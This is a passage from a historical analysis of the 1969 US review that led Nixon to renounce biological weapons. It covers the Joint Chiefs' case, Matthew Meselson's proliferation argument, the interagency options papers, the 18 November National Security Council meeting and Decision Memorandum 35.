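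The Interdepartmental Political-Military Group wrote that other countries could adapt some existing drug and chemical factories to produce such agents. This seems to conflict with Vannoy's answer, but both can be right, because the Group had crude weapons in mind and Vannoy was describing munitions built to American military standards. In an emergency, a government might accept something in between and so wait less than two years.

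A long rebuilding time is a reason to keep a weapon only if the country is likely to need it, and the advisers thought it never would. But this argument is stronger if the Joint Chiefs' other arguments have even a modest chance of being right, because closing the plant was the part of the decision that would take a later President longest to reverse.

### Ignorance about the enemy

The Joint Chiefs' best-supported arguments concerned what the government did not know about other countries' biological weapons. Edward Proctor of the CIA told the National Security Council meeting that he had no information on Soviet plans for such weapons and that the evidence was at best ambiguous. The agency knew of Soviet and Warsaw Pact exercises with chemical weapons but of none with biological ones. Loomis objected that the lack of known exercises proved little, since the best use of biological weapons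 would be secret and would not require them. Kissinger said a Czech chemist had told him of a major effort under way, but he was unsure whether it was chemical or biological. Vannoy said the United States had "zero capability" to determine whether another country could produce the weapons unless inspectors visited the site, and Proctor agreed.

Later events supported the Joint Chiefs on this point, because the Soviet Union went on to run a very large programme that American intelligence failed to measure. But their conclusion did not follow, because an American stockpile would not have revealed what Soviet laboratories were doing or protected anyone from infection. The Interdepartmental Political-Military Group reported that no system for detecting a biological attack was deployed or in prospect, and that no effective preventive treatment existed against a large attack or one with several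 agents. A government worried about an unknown threat had more to gain from working on detection and prevention than from refilling bombs.

Vannoy answered that defence and offence could not be separated, because the country would need offensive weapons to test its defences. Kissinger asked whether purely defensive research was therefore pointless, and Vannoy agreed that it was. Warren Nutter, the Assistant Secretary of Defense who represented the Pentagon's civilians, also thought it hard to draw a line between the two. McRae proposed a line that would let defensive researchers study an agent but leave out the engineering that would allow quick production. The Joint Chiefs won part of this argument, since Decision Memorandum 35 permitted offensive research where a defence required it.

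### Incapacitating agents and the island

Kissinger asked for an example of when the United States might use an incapacitating agent first, and Vannoy described an attack on an island. American forces would spread a disease that caused a high fever within days and kept people in bed for a week or more. They would then, presumably, land while the defenders were too ill to resist. This was the Joint Chiefs' most concrete case. The objection that nuclear weapons made biological ones redundant did not apply, since nobody would use a nuclear bomb to capture an island intact. Nor did the objection about slow retaliation, because the attacker would choose the date.

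Kissinger asked whether the disease would kill people who were already weak. Vannoy acknowledged that there would be some deaths, possibly among children, the elderly and the sick, but said that this was not the weapon's main purpose. If 100,000 people lived on the island, and the disease infected half of them and killed 1% of those infected, 500 people would die before the fighting began, most of them probably civilians. A conventional landing might kill more. The case for the weapon therefore depended on comparing the casualties, which nobody at the meeting could do, given McRae's complaint about the data.

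McRae thought an effective chemical agent would serve better because it would act quickly and its effects would be easier to predict, but the United States had no such agent. Vannoy admitted that its 49 tons of chemical incapacitant were "not very good" and hard to keep stable. On this one point, the Joint Chiefs could say that biological weapons did something no other American weapon did. But the scenario fitted only the narrow exception the National Security Council staff had already allowed, a first strike on an enemy too weak to hit back. When Kissinger asked whether everyone except the Joint Chiefs rejected it, Ronald Spiers of the State Department replied that he thought there was a consensus for keeping only research.

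### A cheap weapon

The weapons were also inexpensive. The programme cost $36.4 million a year, about 0.05 per cent of an $80 billion defence budget, and research spending had already fallen by about a quarter from its 1964 peak. At that price the Joint Chiefs could reasonably present the programme as insurance worth buying even against an unlikely danger.

However, that price covered only the existing programme, and the National Security Council staff noted that the government would have to expand it to have the full capability the Joint Chiefs wanted. Low cost was also a drawback because it could help other countries acquire biological weapons. When Kissinger asked whether they were easier to produce than some of the alternatives, Vannoy agreed and added that they would be highly effective against civilians. Kissinger then asked whether countries could acquire them before acquiring nuclear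 weapons, and everyone at the table, including Vannoy, agreed that they could.

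## Why would American biological weapons have helped weaker states?

A poor country without nuclear arms could use biological weapons to threaten cities it had no other way to destroy. American research could help such a country by showing that the weapons were feasible and how to make them. The programme also set an example, since decades of work by a great military power gave other governments reason to think the weapons were valuable. On this view, the weapons the United States was developing would mainly benefit its weaker enemies.

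Matthew Meselson was the argument's most persistent advocate. Biologists knew him for the Meselson-Stahl experiment, which showed how DNA copies itself. He estimated that from 1963 on he spent at least a quarter of his time working against chemical and biological weapons. The interviewer in Statecraft's *How to Ban Biological Weapons* credits him alone with Nixon's later decision to end toxin research.

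### A summer at the arms control agency

In 1963 Paul Doty, then a member of PSAC, persuaded Meselson to spend the summer as a consultant to President Kennedy's new Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. The agency assigned him to study European nuclear defence, but he soon decided that he could contribute little in one summer. He switched to chemical and biological warfare, which no civilian agency had yet seriously reviewed, according to *Matthew Meselson and the United States Policy on Chemical and Biological Warfare*, a 1970s chapter on scientists who tried to influence the government from outside. Officials let him read a lot of secret material, and the Army gave him and James Watson, a co-discoverer of DNA's structure, a tour of Fort Detrick.

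Meselson concluded that the supposed merits of biological weapons were reasons for the United States not to pursue them. The weapons might be cheap, suited to attacking large populations, and most effective in a surprise attack. Those qualities might appeal to a country with few resources, but a rich country with large cities and a nuclear arsenal had no reason to help others obtain such weapons. He asked why the government should encourage work that would make mass killing easy for smaller nations or terrorist groups.

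His report to the agency had little effect. He had filled it with secret information to give it authority, and later thought that the secrecy had kept it from circulating. The report may have encouraged the agency to begin some modest studies of its own in 1964.

Meselson also worried that his own campaign could spread the weapons, since criticising the American programme in public meant describing it, which might interest foreign governments. By 1966 he had decided that keeping quiet would no longer prevent that interest, because American forces were using tear gas and herbicides on a massive scale in Vietnam and American officers kept describing chemical and biological weapons as the weapons of the future. The Army had run its own publicity campaign in 1959, with generals giving speeches and General Rothschild writing in Harper's magazine. Meselson said that the United States, of all countries,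 "conspicuously pioneers in this area".

### The agency's draft policy

The agency took up the question of spread in April 1966, when its deputy director, Adrian Fisher, sent a draft policy to other departments. *Memorandum From the Deputy Director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency* started from the hypothesis that the spread of lethal chemical and biological weapons to more states was against the national interest. The agency complained that earlier drafts from the Defense and State Departments had given this danger too little weight. It conceded that studies in early 1964 had found no imminent spread, but said warning signs had increased since then, particularly from Israel, Iraq, Indonesia and the United Arab Republic (Egypt).

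The draft would have required the government to avoid any action that might encourage another state to acquire biological weapons, mostly through secrecy. The United States would share technical data only with Britain, Canada, Australia and France, under existing arrangements, and would closely control what it told the public. It would seek an international agreement against the spread of biological weapons only after it had one for nuclear weapons. It would pursue the complete elimination of biological weapons only when it had adequate means of verification.

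In 1966 the agency accepted Meselson's premise that American conduct could encourage others to acquire biological weapons, but it did not conclude that the United States should stop making them. Secrecy could at best delay the spread of knowledge, and it could not prevent the programme from setting an example, since everyone knew that it existed.

The Joint Chiefs recommended in May 1966 that the Pentagon take no action on the draft until the government had a national policy on the weapons, or at least until the Pentagon had its own position. Their memorandum, which Mauroni reprints, did not discuss the draft's merits.

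### The scientists' petition

Meselson and his Harvard colleague John Edsall were meanwhile collecting signatures for a petition to President Johnson. With a younger biochemist, Milton Leitenberg, Meselson approached prominent scientists of moderate politics first, expecting more liberal ones to follow readily. They released a preliminary version in September 1966 with 22 signatures, seven from Nobel Prize winners. The Federation of American Scientists then wrote to all 2,500 of its members. When a group of scientists delivered the petition on 14 February 1967, it had more than 5,000 signatures, including those of 127 members of the National Academy of Sciences.

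The signatories asked for a White House study of policy on the weapons, an end to the use of chemical weapons against people and crops in Vietnam, and a declaration that the United States would not use chemical or biological weapons first. They opposed anything that would weaken existing restraints on use, but none of the specific requests that Donald Hornig, Johnson's science adviser, listed for the President concerned the spread of weapons to poorer countries. The petition raised public awareness of the subject more than it advanced the proliferation argument.

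The chapter on Meselson concludes that Johnson seems to have ignored the petition, but the papers in Mauroni's collection suggest he took a little more interest. PSAC had already recommended a public promise not to use biological weapons first. Hornig repeated the advice on the day the petition arrived, telling Johnson that the scientists were not simply disguising criticism of the war. Johnson asked Walt Rostow, his national security adviser, to look into such a statement, and by March the staff had drafted one. The State Department agreed to it with a small change. The Joint Chiefs objected that it would close off options that belonged to the President, and in May McNamara also advised against making a statement then.

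### The Senate testimony

Meselson set out his reasoning most fully on 30 April 1969, at a closed hearing whose censored transcript appeared that June as the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Chemical and Biological Warfare* (1969). He argued that the first country to develop a weapon has to find out what works, which usually takes far more skill and effort than reproducing an existing weapon. How easily small powers could obtain chemical and biological weapons would therefore depend heavily on the great powers' programmes and, for a limited time, on how well the great powers kept their results secret.

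Some knowledge was already reaching other countries through official channels. Senator Fulbright, the committee's chairman, asked whether foreign officers visiting the United States received instruction in chemical and biological weapons or could inspect the facilities. Meselson said yes, and the censors removed what followed. The Army's unclassified field manual gave performance figures for biological weapons, although it attributed the figures to invented diseases such as "Lugo fatigue" and "September fever".

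Meselson also thought that a small power was unlikely to develop biological weapons except as a deterrent, and that even this would be extremely risky unless large powers had already made it acceptable to possess the weapons and threaten others with them. An American stockpile could therefore encourage a small power to develop its own, even if it learned nothing technical from the American one.

He asked the senators to imagine the world 10 or 20 years later if these restraints had gone. Guerrillas with a few nerve gas shells could terrorise a city, he said, and they would gain more from the gas than the government, because guerrillas usually know where government troops are, while the troops seldom know where the guerrillas are. He added that if the weapons became commonplace, a few maniacs might also use them.

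His recommendations were more cautious than the policy Nixon announced seven months later. He saw no sense in an American stockpile of biological weapons, and he warned against research and production that "places these weapons in the hands of others". But he would have kept whatever capability proved necessary to stop another country from using them. He mainly proposed ratifying the Geneva Protocol, because a treaty would bind later presidents and stop junior officials from sending the White House proposals for first use.

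Meselson (1969) took up ratification again in September in *The United States and the Geneva Protocol of 1925*, which reviewed the treaty's history and the main considerations for and against joining it. According to the Meselson CBW Archive's *Nixon Biological Weapons Decision 1969*, the paper was 13 pages long and circulated privately. Ratification would have set a better American example on the use of biological weapons, but the Protocol banned only their use, so Fort Detrick could have kept producing the knowledge he feared others would copy.

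### When renunciation pays

The argument compares a benefit with a risk, and a simple inequality makes the comparison explicit. It is an illustration, and nobody in 1969 put the matter this way. Renouncing a weapon pays when

B < P × L

where B is the benefit of keeping the weapon, L is the loss if a hostile state acquires it, and P is the rise in the chance of that happening which results from keeping it. Suppose that B is 1 and L is 10, in whatever units measure national security. Renunciation then pays if keeping the weapon raises the chance of a hostile state acquiring it by more than 10 percentage points.

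P is the difference between a hostile state's chance of acquiring the weapon if the American programme continues and its chance if the programme stops. If those chances are 30 and 28 per cent, P is only 2 percentage points. The danger may be serious, but giving up American weapons would do little to reduce it.

The table gives the rise in risk that would justify renunciation for other values of B and L.

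| Benefit of keeping the weapon (B) | Loss if a hostile state acquires it (L) | P must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 points |
| 0.2 | 10 | 2 points |
| 1 | 5 | 20 points |
| 0.2 | 5 | 4 points |

The proliferation argument therefore depended on the judgment that biological weapons had little military value. If the scientists were right that this value was close to zero, even a slight effect on other countries would justify giving the weapons up, but the effect would have to be large if the weapons filled a real gap, as the Joint Chiefs claimed.

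The case for renunciation is stronger because more than one state might acquire the weapon. If the American programme raised the chance of acquisition by 2 percentage points in each of ten hostile states, and each acquisition harmed the United States by 10 units, the expected harm would be 2 units, twice the original benefit of 1. But adding up the harm this way probably overstates the total, because a second or third hostile state might add less danger than the first.

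The Joint Chiefs could have replied that an American stockpile would reduce L by deterring the new owner from using its weapons. The scientists thought nuclear weapons would provide that deterrence anyway.

### Would others have followed the American example?

The weakest part of the argument is the claim that American biological weapons would encourage other governments to seek their own. Meselson told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that the United States could have an important and "possibly decisive" effect on what restrains or encourages chemical and biological warfare. *Behind the Nixon Policy for Chemical and Biological Warfare*, his article about Nixon's decision, opens with the same sentence. This is plausible for the most powerful country in the world, but in the published testimony Meselson named no government that had sought biological weapons because the Americans had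 them.

The best evidence against him is an estimate that American intelligence agencies completed in October 1964 of whether biological and chemical weapons would spread beyond the Soviet bloc over the next three years or so. The agencies found few obstacles for any reasonably modern state, and even for many less developed ones. The basic technology was available from open sources, ordinary industry already had much of the equipment, and the costs were relatively small. The agencies judged that almost any semi-industrialised country could acquire enough of these weapons for one or two attacks on important targets. If that was right, such countries did not need American research, and ending it would not remove the information already available to them.

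The analysts nevertheless saw no trend towards the spread of biological weapons and did not think it likely. Their reasons had little to do with the American programme. A country that acquired the weapons would show its neighbours how easily they could do the same. It would then need defences, and protecting civilians as well as soldiers would be almost prohibitively expensive. Any spread, they thought, would probably come from regional rivals who feared and suspected each other, each responding to the other. Israel and Egypt, two of the four countries that worried Fisher, had reason to fear each other whatever the United States did with its own programme.

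Egypt's war in Yemen is a real example of a weaker state using such weapons, though they were chemical rather than biological. American diplomats passed on reports that one Egyptian gas attack in January 1967 had killed 155 people. Meselson told the senators that the Egyptians had begun with tear gas, moved on to mustard gas and phosgene, and perhaps used a nerve gas in 1967. He said their early bombs were crude and improvised, and a British chemist who had worked in Cairo told him that Egyptian chemists could make nerve gas themselves. The case supports the claim that a poorer state without nuclear weapons might find such weapons useful. It also suggests that a government at war could acquire them without copying an American design.

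Mauroni, commenting on the 1964 estimate half a century later, argued that a country's motives matter more than its access to knowledge. He wrote that technical knowledge and industry had spread widely since the 1960s without a matching growth in chemical and biological weapons. This counts against the idea that American research would have been decisive in helping weaker states acquire biological weapons. It counts less against Meselson's point about legitimacy, because legitimacy affects what governments want. The intelligence analysts listed an almost universal popular abhorrence of the weapons among the restraints on their spread, and a great power that treated germs as ordinary weapons might have weakened that abhorrence. In December 1966 the UN General Assembly had voted 91 to none to call on all states to observe the principles of the Geneva Protocol, a sign that governments at least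 wanted to be seen supporting the rule.

But American restraint was likely to be least persuasive to the countries that worried Meselson. The United States could do without biological weapons largely because it had nuclear ones. A poor government with a dangerous neighbour could accept the American reasoning and still conclude that it did not apply to its own situation.

P was therefore probably small, although no one could measure it. Renunciation could still make sense. If P was 3 percentage points and L was 10, the expected loss from keeping the weapons was 0.3, enough to justify giving up a benefit of 0.2 but not a benefit of 1. Anyone who already thought the weapons nearly useless could therefore accept weak evidence about foreign governments, while the Joint Chiefs, who valued the weapons more, had good reason to ask for stronger evidence.

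### "Ridiculous weapons" that others might want

Meselson's testimony seems contradictory. He told the senators that biological arms were "ridiculous weapons" for strategic use, because they might not work and would leave an enemy's missiles intact. When Senator Symington asked whether Switzerland or Israel could build one, Meselson doubted that either could make a reliable weapon without extensive research and testing. Yet his written statement warned that chemical and biological weapons could be exceedingly cheap, relatively easy to produce and quick to spread. People sometimes called chemical weapons the "poor man's atomic bomb", and Meselson had much the same fear about biological weapons.

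Part of the answer is in the written statement, where he said the weapons would be cheap "once developed". Making a living agent behave predictably took years of expensive trials, and the United States was paying for those. If Switzerland could not build a reliable weapon alone, American results would be worth more to it. The intelligence analysts thought the weapons were easy to acquire, but they had in mind a crude capability for an attack or two. Both judgments can be right, in which case American work could have done little for a state content with a crude weapon but a good deal for one that wanted a reliable weapon.

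A weapon's usefulness also depends on who owns it. Fulbright asked Meselson what he would advise if the United States had no other deterrent and faced a determined enemy. Meselson said he would then favour developing biological weapons. A government in that position might accept a weapon that worked only half the time, because an enemy could not be sure it would fail.

Some tension remains, because unreliability makes a weapon less dangerous in an enemy's hands as well as less useful in one's own. Anyone who stresses that biological weapons are unreliable must therefore also accept a smaller loss (L). In the table, halving L from 10 to 5 doubles the rise in risk needed to justify renunciation. The case for renunciation still holds because the American nuclear arsenal also kept the benefit of biological weapons to the United States small, without reducing the harm an enemy could do with them.

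The argument that weaker states could cheaply copy American weapons applied even more strongly to chemical weapons. Meselson thought that a considerable number of smaller nations could make nerve gas without great economic strain, and the guerrillas in his example carried gas rather than germs. Yet Nixon kept the chemical arsenal. In the inequality, P may well have been higher for nerve gas than for anthrax, but B was also higher because many officials and scientists still saw some use for chemical retaliation against Soviet forces in Europe. The danger of helping weaker states was much more likely to persuade a government to give up a weapon it hardly valued than one it thought it might need.

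## How did the assessments reach Nixon's decision?

The review that ended the biological programme began on 30 April 1969, when Defense Secretary Laird asked Kissinger for an immediate National Security Council review of chemical and biological weapons. Meselson testified to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee the same day. Kissinger recommended a study to Nixon, and the agencies received their orders on 28 May in NSSM 59. According to a summary by the Office of the Historian, they were to examine American policy, the programmes and the plans for using the weapons, the problems that had arisen, and the effect on relations with allies.

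Three interagency groups shared the work, and the PSAC panel wrote a separate report. The Interdepartmental Political-Military Group, under Ronald Spiers of the State Department, had to combine the agencies' views in a single paper for the Council. This arrangement helped the scientists because DuBridge could send their conclusions straight to Kissinger, while the Joint Chiefs' views went through Laird's department and then Spiers's group before the Council met. Meselson also had personal access to the White House because he and Kissinger had been colleagues at Harvard. According to the National Security Archive, a research institute that publishes declassified documents, he gave Kissinger studies of the weapons' high risk and limited usefulness.

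### Laird and the Pentagon's advice

Laird kept a close watch on his department's contribution. In August he told Warren Nutter, the assistant secretary responsible for it, to include the views of every interested part of the Pentagon and to consult him while staff drafted papers on the main questions. He added by hand, "As you know I requested this study and I'm most interested in it". Laird also withdrew the paper on military options, so the case for keeping the weapons did not go forward as the Pentagon's official view.

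The withdrawal probably delayed the study. In September Morton Halperin of the National Security Council staff warned Kissinger that the Pentagon's contribution would be late, and Spiers wrote to him about the consequences. Kissinger moved the deadline for the whole study to 5 October. The delay was harder on diplomats at the United Nations, because the General Assembly was about to debate a Soviet proposal to ban both classes of weapon. In early October the State Department had to tell its delegation how to get through the debate without a settled policy. Charles Yost, the American representative at the United Nations, wrote to Kissinger that continued delay would put his delegation in considerable difficulty.

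The Defense Department's submission of 8 October surprised the Joint Chiefs. Laird's civilian staff wanted to keep only a defensive research programme. Spiers's group had a first version of the combined paper, dated 15 October, so the Joint Chiefs had about two weeks to seek changes before the Review Group met.

Defense Secretary Laird's position mattered more to the scientists than that of any other agency head. If the Pentagon had been united in defending the weapons, PSAC would have been asking Nixon to overrule the department responsible for them. Because Laird supported the scientists' main recommendation, Nixon could accept it without overruling his Secretary of Defense.

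### The Review Group

Kissinger's staff expected little disagreement on 30 October. Michael Guhin, who handled the subject for them, had outlined the agencies' probable positions. In the *Talking Points Prepared for the President’s Assistant for National Security Affairs (Kissinger)*, the staff noted "general agreement" on research for defensive purposes alone. They also assumed that the Pine Bluff plant would remain ready, so that the country could quickly resume making agents for offensive use. That would let the government give up its stockpile and still keep the means of replacing it.

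At the meeting, Kissinger treated the plant's future as undecided. According to the National Security Council's minutes, he said the Council had to settle whether the country should do offensive as well as defensive research and whether it should keep production facilities. Spiers told him that a programme limited to research would not include production plants, except what was needed to make agents for testing defences. Vannoy said that Pine Bluff was already spending about $5 million a year on producing agents for research.

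Kissinger was wary of giving biological weapons too much attention. He pointed out that they had a low priority in the government and that high-level interest sometimes raises a programme's priority. He thought the lack of interest was a form of tacit arms control. If he was right, a presidential decision to keep the weapons might have led to a larger programme than the one Nixon inherited.

The group sent the paper back and asked for seven changes. Spiers and his colleagues had to sort its 11 issues under three headings, explain the difference between offensive and defensive research, and add the British draft treaty as a question for decision. They made most of the changes within two weeks. Kissinger had also pressed for a definition of an adequate force for chemical retaliation, but they could not provide one. Vannoy had proposed eight tons of agent per division per day, enough, in combination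 with conventional weapons, to destroy the Warsaw Pact's forces. The revised paper recorded that the agencies did not agree.

### The options paper of 10 November

The Interdepartmental Political-Military Group began the policy part of the new paper with the points that every agency accepted. The country needed to put more emphasis on defence, whatever else the President decided. It also needed better intelligence on other countries' weapons, and it should continue to promise not to use lethal agents first. The Group then listed arguments for and against each option but did not weigh them. In the biological part, it also did not name the agencies that held each view.

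There were three arguments for keeping lethal biological weapons. The weapons might help deter an enemy from using its own, the United States could not rebuild the capability within the likely warning time, and keeping them provided a hedge, at very little cost, against an enemy developing an agent for which there was no ready defence. The arguments against keeping them were that control over the area of effect was uncertain, that they did not seem necessary to deter a strategic biological attack, and that they would limit American flexibility on arms control.

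The scientists' case was weaker in this list than it had been in October, when the National Security Council staff described the weapons as relatively uncontrollable and found "no clearly defined military utility" in lethal ones. The November paper called control only "uncertain". According to a footnote to that judgment, the agents needed large safety zones but could be controlled in non-strategic attacks, "based on results of testing to date". The footnote's wording matches the Joint Chiefs' reading of the field trials and may have come from the changes they proposed.

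The Group also left the slowness of biological retaliation out of its arguments against lethal weapons, although Kissinger had put it first when he summarised those arguments on 30 October. In its paper's introduction, the Group mentioned the incubation period, but only as a reason why the agents did not suit battlefields. It also omitted PSAC's fears about animal reservoirs and mutation, remarking only that some diseases could spread beyond the people first infected.

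The most surprising omission from the President's main briefing paper was Meselson's argument that the American programme might help weaker countries arm themselves. The Group cited the danger of proliferation elsewhere in the paper, as an objection to tear gas in combat and as a reason to ratify the Geneva Protocol, but did not list it as a reason to give up biological weapons. Yet everyone at the Review Group had agreed that a country could acquire biological weapons before nuclear ones. The Group may have doubted that American restraint would make much difference, since it described the important technology as widely known and easy to obtain from open sources.

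The Group repeated the Joint Chiefs' example of using incapacitating agents in an amphibious landing and added two other possible uses: disrupting an enemy's rear areas and overcoming isolated pockets of troops. It warned that most nations, including most American allies, would regard first use as contrary to international law and the Geneva Protocol. This objection did not depend on expert findings about how the agents worked.

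The Group gave its most balanced treatment to research. A programme of both offensive and defensive research would minimise the risk of technological surprise and shorten the time needed to respond to a new threat, but foreigners could see it as preparation for biological war. Defensive research alone would be cheaper and avoid that suspicion, but it would produce less knowledge, the country would lose some of its expertise, and the danger of technological surprise would increase. The agencies agreed that even a defensive programme needed some offensive work, so the choice was how much offensive work to do.

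### Kissinger's version

Kissinger reduced this material to a short paper, "Issues for Decision", which he sent to Nixon on 17 November, the day before the Council met. Mauroni reprints it. Kissinger offered four choices on biological weapons:

1. Keep both lethal and incapacitating weapons.
2. Keep incapacitating weapons only.
3. Do research for both offensive and defensive purposes.
4. Do research for defensive purposes only, "and to Protect against Technological surprise".

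Kissinger gave arguments for keeping a full capability and for limiting the country to research, but he did not compare the two research programmes. Nixon therefore received Option 3 without any argument for it. The wording of Option 4 also reversed a point in the longer paper, where Spiers's group had listed a greater danger of technological surprise as a disadvantage of defensive research. Kissinger said that defensive research would provide protection against such surprise.

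Kissinger could defend the change on two grounds. He recommended allowing enough offensive research to guard against surprise, which would have met some of the objection, and no agency backed Option 3. All except the Joint Chiefs supported Option 4. But offensive research was the obvious compromise between the Joint Chiefs and the other agencies, and a President who read only this paper had little reason to consider it.

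Kissinger shortened the expert findings again. He wrote that the "control and effectiveness" of biological weapons were uncertain, and that American nuclear weapons already deterred their strategic use. He left out the footnote claiming the weapons could be controlled, so this part of the paper was more favourable to the scientists than the version of 10 November. He also left out the future of the production plant, although he had named it in October as one of the two matters for the Council. The argument about weaker states was still missing.

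Kissinger also sent Nixon the longer paper, along with other background documents, including an intelligence estimate of Soviet chemical and biological warfare. This was probably the February 1969 estimate that the CIA had cited at the Review Group meeting. According to a note in the minutes of that meeting, the intelligence agencies had since re-examined the evidence for the estimate, and parts of it were out of date. The PSAC report is not among the enclosures listed in an editor's note in Mauroni's collection, but the list may be incomplete.

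On the evening of 17 November, Laird telephoned Kissinger to complain that the options paper neglected public affairs. He said that nobody could support biological warfare but people could support biological research. When they spoke again shortly before noon the next day, Laird said he did not consider biological warfare a strategic weapon, and Kissinger agreed that the country should keep research for defensive purposes. Spiers had advised William Rogers, the Secretary of State, to support Laird's positions. Laird, Kissinger and the State Department's experts therefore agreed about biological weapons before the Council met that afternoon.

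### The Council meeting of 18 November

The Council met in the Cabinet Room for an hour and 43 minutes. Nixon opened by calling chemical and biological warfare a "difficult and unpleasant subject about which we have little real knowledge". Richard Helms, the Director of Central Intelligence, had planned to begin his briefing by admitting that the United States knew very little about Soviet capabilities. Nixon said he hoped they knew more about American capabilities.

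General Earle Wheeler, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, spoke about chemical weapons first and at greater length. He said the main value of biological weapons was deterrence, and admitted that the country had only a modest ability to retaliate, with stockpiles "in terms of pounds, not tons". He warned that the government would have to answer a biological attack with massive conventional force or nuclear weapons, and that a nuclear reply risked escalation. He said Pine Bluff could begin production in 30 days but would take years to reopen if it closed. The Joint Chiefs therefore wanted to keep the existing stockpile and the option of producing more.

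Wheeler emphasised how little this would cost. Research, development and testing took 80 per cent of the biological budget, leaving $7 million a year for agents and delivery systems. His figure matches the interagency estimate for replenishing the stocks and running the plant. Since everyone expected some research to continue, $7 million was roughly the most the government would save by giving up the weapons.

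DuBridge then brought back the argument that both briefing papers had left out. He said the value of biological retaliation was unclear because the agents could take two weeks to incubate and a reply could take another two weeks. He also said scientists did not know how the agents would spread and were unsure about possible epidemics. He was less definite than the PSAC panel, whose recommendations he had endorsed in October, and told the Council that the whole issue was "not clear from the scientific side". The minutes do not show him mentioning the panel or its report.

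Nixon asked whether the British draft treaty would allow defensive research. Philip Farley of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency was not sure, but Rogers thought the language was flexible enough. Wheeler then gave way, saying, "We don't feel as strongly about BW [biological warfare] as about CW [chemical warfare]," and asked for a minimal defensive research programme. He did not expressly withdraw his request to keep the stockpile, but the minutes show no further attempt to defend it.

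Wheeler gave no reason for the change. No new evidence about the weapons had come up since he first spoke, and DuBridge's objections were familiar. The most likely explanation is that the Joint Chiefs cared more about keeping chemical weapons. Vannoy had told the Review Group that they would fight for a chemical capability, and Wheeler avoided a quarrel that might have endangered that capability by asking for little on biological weapons. His remark does not show that the scientists had persuaded him.

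Laird, who spoke later, was more definite. He said that biological weapons had no deterrent value and that the United States should renounce biological warfare while continuing research and immunisation. He wanted to treat biological and chemical weapons separately because opponents of biological weapons also tended to oppose chemical ones, which he considered necessary for deterrence. Laird had called the options paper a good study but complained that it contained no plan for dealing with Congress and the public. Nixon said it was "not a good paper."

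The table compares the agencies' positions on biological weapons before the meeting, according to Kissinger's paper, with what their leaders said at it.

| Agency | Position before the meeting | Position at the meeting |
|---|---|---|
| Joint Chiefs (Wheeler) | Keep a full capability | Asked to keep the stockpile and production option, then for minimal defensive research |
| Office of the Secretary of Defense (Laird) | Defensive research only | Renounce biological warfare; continue research and immunisation |
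| State Department (Rogers) | Defensive research only | Saw little disagreement and wanted prompt decisions |
| Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (Farley) | Defensive research only | Welcomed a limit to research, but wanted security needs settled first |
| Office of Science and Technology (DuBridge) | Defensive research only | Doubted the value of retaliation |

Nobody at the meeting argued that American biological weapons would help weaker states. Nixon did not explicitly state a decision on biological weapons. He spoke of taking a "forthcoming position" and suggested moving some research to the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare, where the government could still get the information it needed. "That relaxes the scientists," he said. Kissinger advised him to reflect for a day before they issued a formal order. Nixon asked for a simple statement within 48 hours and wanted to release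 it that Sunday, 23 November, but he announced the decision on Tuesday, 25 November.

### Decision Memorandum 35

On 24 November, Kissinger told the British embassy about the coming decisions, and the next day he issued Decision Memorandum 35. He addressed it to Laird, Rogers and the head of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, among others, and Wheeler received a copy. On the morning of 25 November, Admiral Thomas Moorer, the head of the Navy and one of the Joint Chiefs, helped explain the decisions to members of Congress, a sign that the military would not resist them in public.

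In this top-secret National Security Council order, Kissinger adopted most of the PSAC panel's recommendations, including the one to limit research to defensive purposes. The panel had also advised the government to destroy its stocks, but Kissinger only told Laird to submit recommendations on disposal. He did not mention Pine Bluff, so the answer to his October question about production had to be inferred from the limit on research. He also left out toxins, and had to order a separate study of them on 31 December.

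Kissinger gave no reasons in the memorandum. Nixon gave reasons in his public statement, but they differed from those in the official papers. He said that biological weapons might cause global epidemics and "impair the health of future generations". Neither the options paper nor Kissinger's summary contained these claims. DuBridge had told the Council only that scientists were unsure about epidemics, so Nixon presented the scientists' least certain worry as a main reason for the decision. He omitted their stronger arguments that retaliation would be slow and that nuclear weapons made biological ones redundant.

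Laird soon wrote as if the new policy had already been carried out. In a memorandum of 9 December, which Mauroni also reprints, he said that the United States had no biological warfare capability and did not plan to have one, although the stocks at Pine Bluff still existed.

The memorandum's exception for research into "those offensive aspects" that bore on defence had wide support. Spiers had described a similar consensus at the Review Group, and the agencies had accepted the idea in the options paper. Kissinger's final wording, which required researchers to connect offensive work to a defensive need, was narrower than his recommendation to Nixon. The recommendation would have allowed enough offensive research to protect against technological surprise, which could have justified a great deal of work because almost any new agent might be a surprise.

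The exception was hard to reconcile with Nixon's support for the British draft treaty. On 30 October Kissinger had asked whether offensive research for defensive purposes would be consistent with the draft, and Spiers had said no. In the memorandum, Kissinger avoided the conflict by associating the United States only with the draft's "principles and objectives" and asking the agencies to advise later on its specific provisions.

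Nixon did not specify how much offensive research a defence required. The memorandum left oversight to an annual review by the Under Secretaries Committee, a group of senior officials from the main agencies. The Interdepartmental Political-Military Group's *Annual Review of US Chemical Warfare and Biological Research Programs* (1970) covered the first year, up to 1 November 1970. The group's members were judging the limits of an exception that their own agencies had helped to write.

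## Did the expert assessments cause the renunciation?

Nixon's policy on biological weapons closely matched what his scientific advisers had recommended, but he may have had other reasons for adopting it. Kissinger gave no reasons in Decision Memorandum 35, and Nixon's public reasons differed from those in his briefing papers. The National Security Archive notes that neither man mentioned the decision in his memoirs. Susan Wright (1990) wrote in *Preventing a Biological Arms Race* that the precise reasons "remain obscure".

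The simplest explanation is that the advisers convinced the government that the weapons had little military utility. Other explanations emphasise protest over the Vietnam War, a wish to protect chemical weapons, the strategic arms talks, moral revulsion, or the programme's lack of a powerful defender in the Pentagon. All of these factors were present in 1969, so it is hard to separate their effects without comparing that year's decision with others. Nixon kept chemical weapons after the same review. Three months later he gave up toxins, although his science adviser had recommended keeping some of them. President Johnson had taken no action on biological weapons, although his scientists had also urged restraint.

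### Protest and Congress

The National Security Archive gives most weight to public criticism, fuelled by the Vietnam War, which the administration "felt an urgent need" to address. The deaths of sheep at Dugway in March 1968, more than 6,000 by some estimates, had already made chemical testing controversial. In February 1969 an NBC television programme on chemical and biological weapons caught the attention of Richard McCarthy, a Democratic congressman from New York, who became the weapons' leading opponent in the House. That July a nerve agent leaked at an American depot on Okinawa and made about two dozen people ill. Newspapers then revealed that the United States had been secretly storing chemical weapons on the island.

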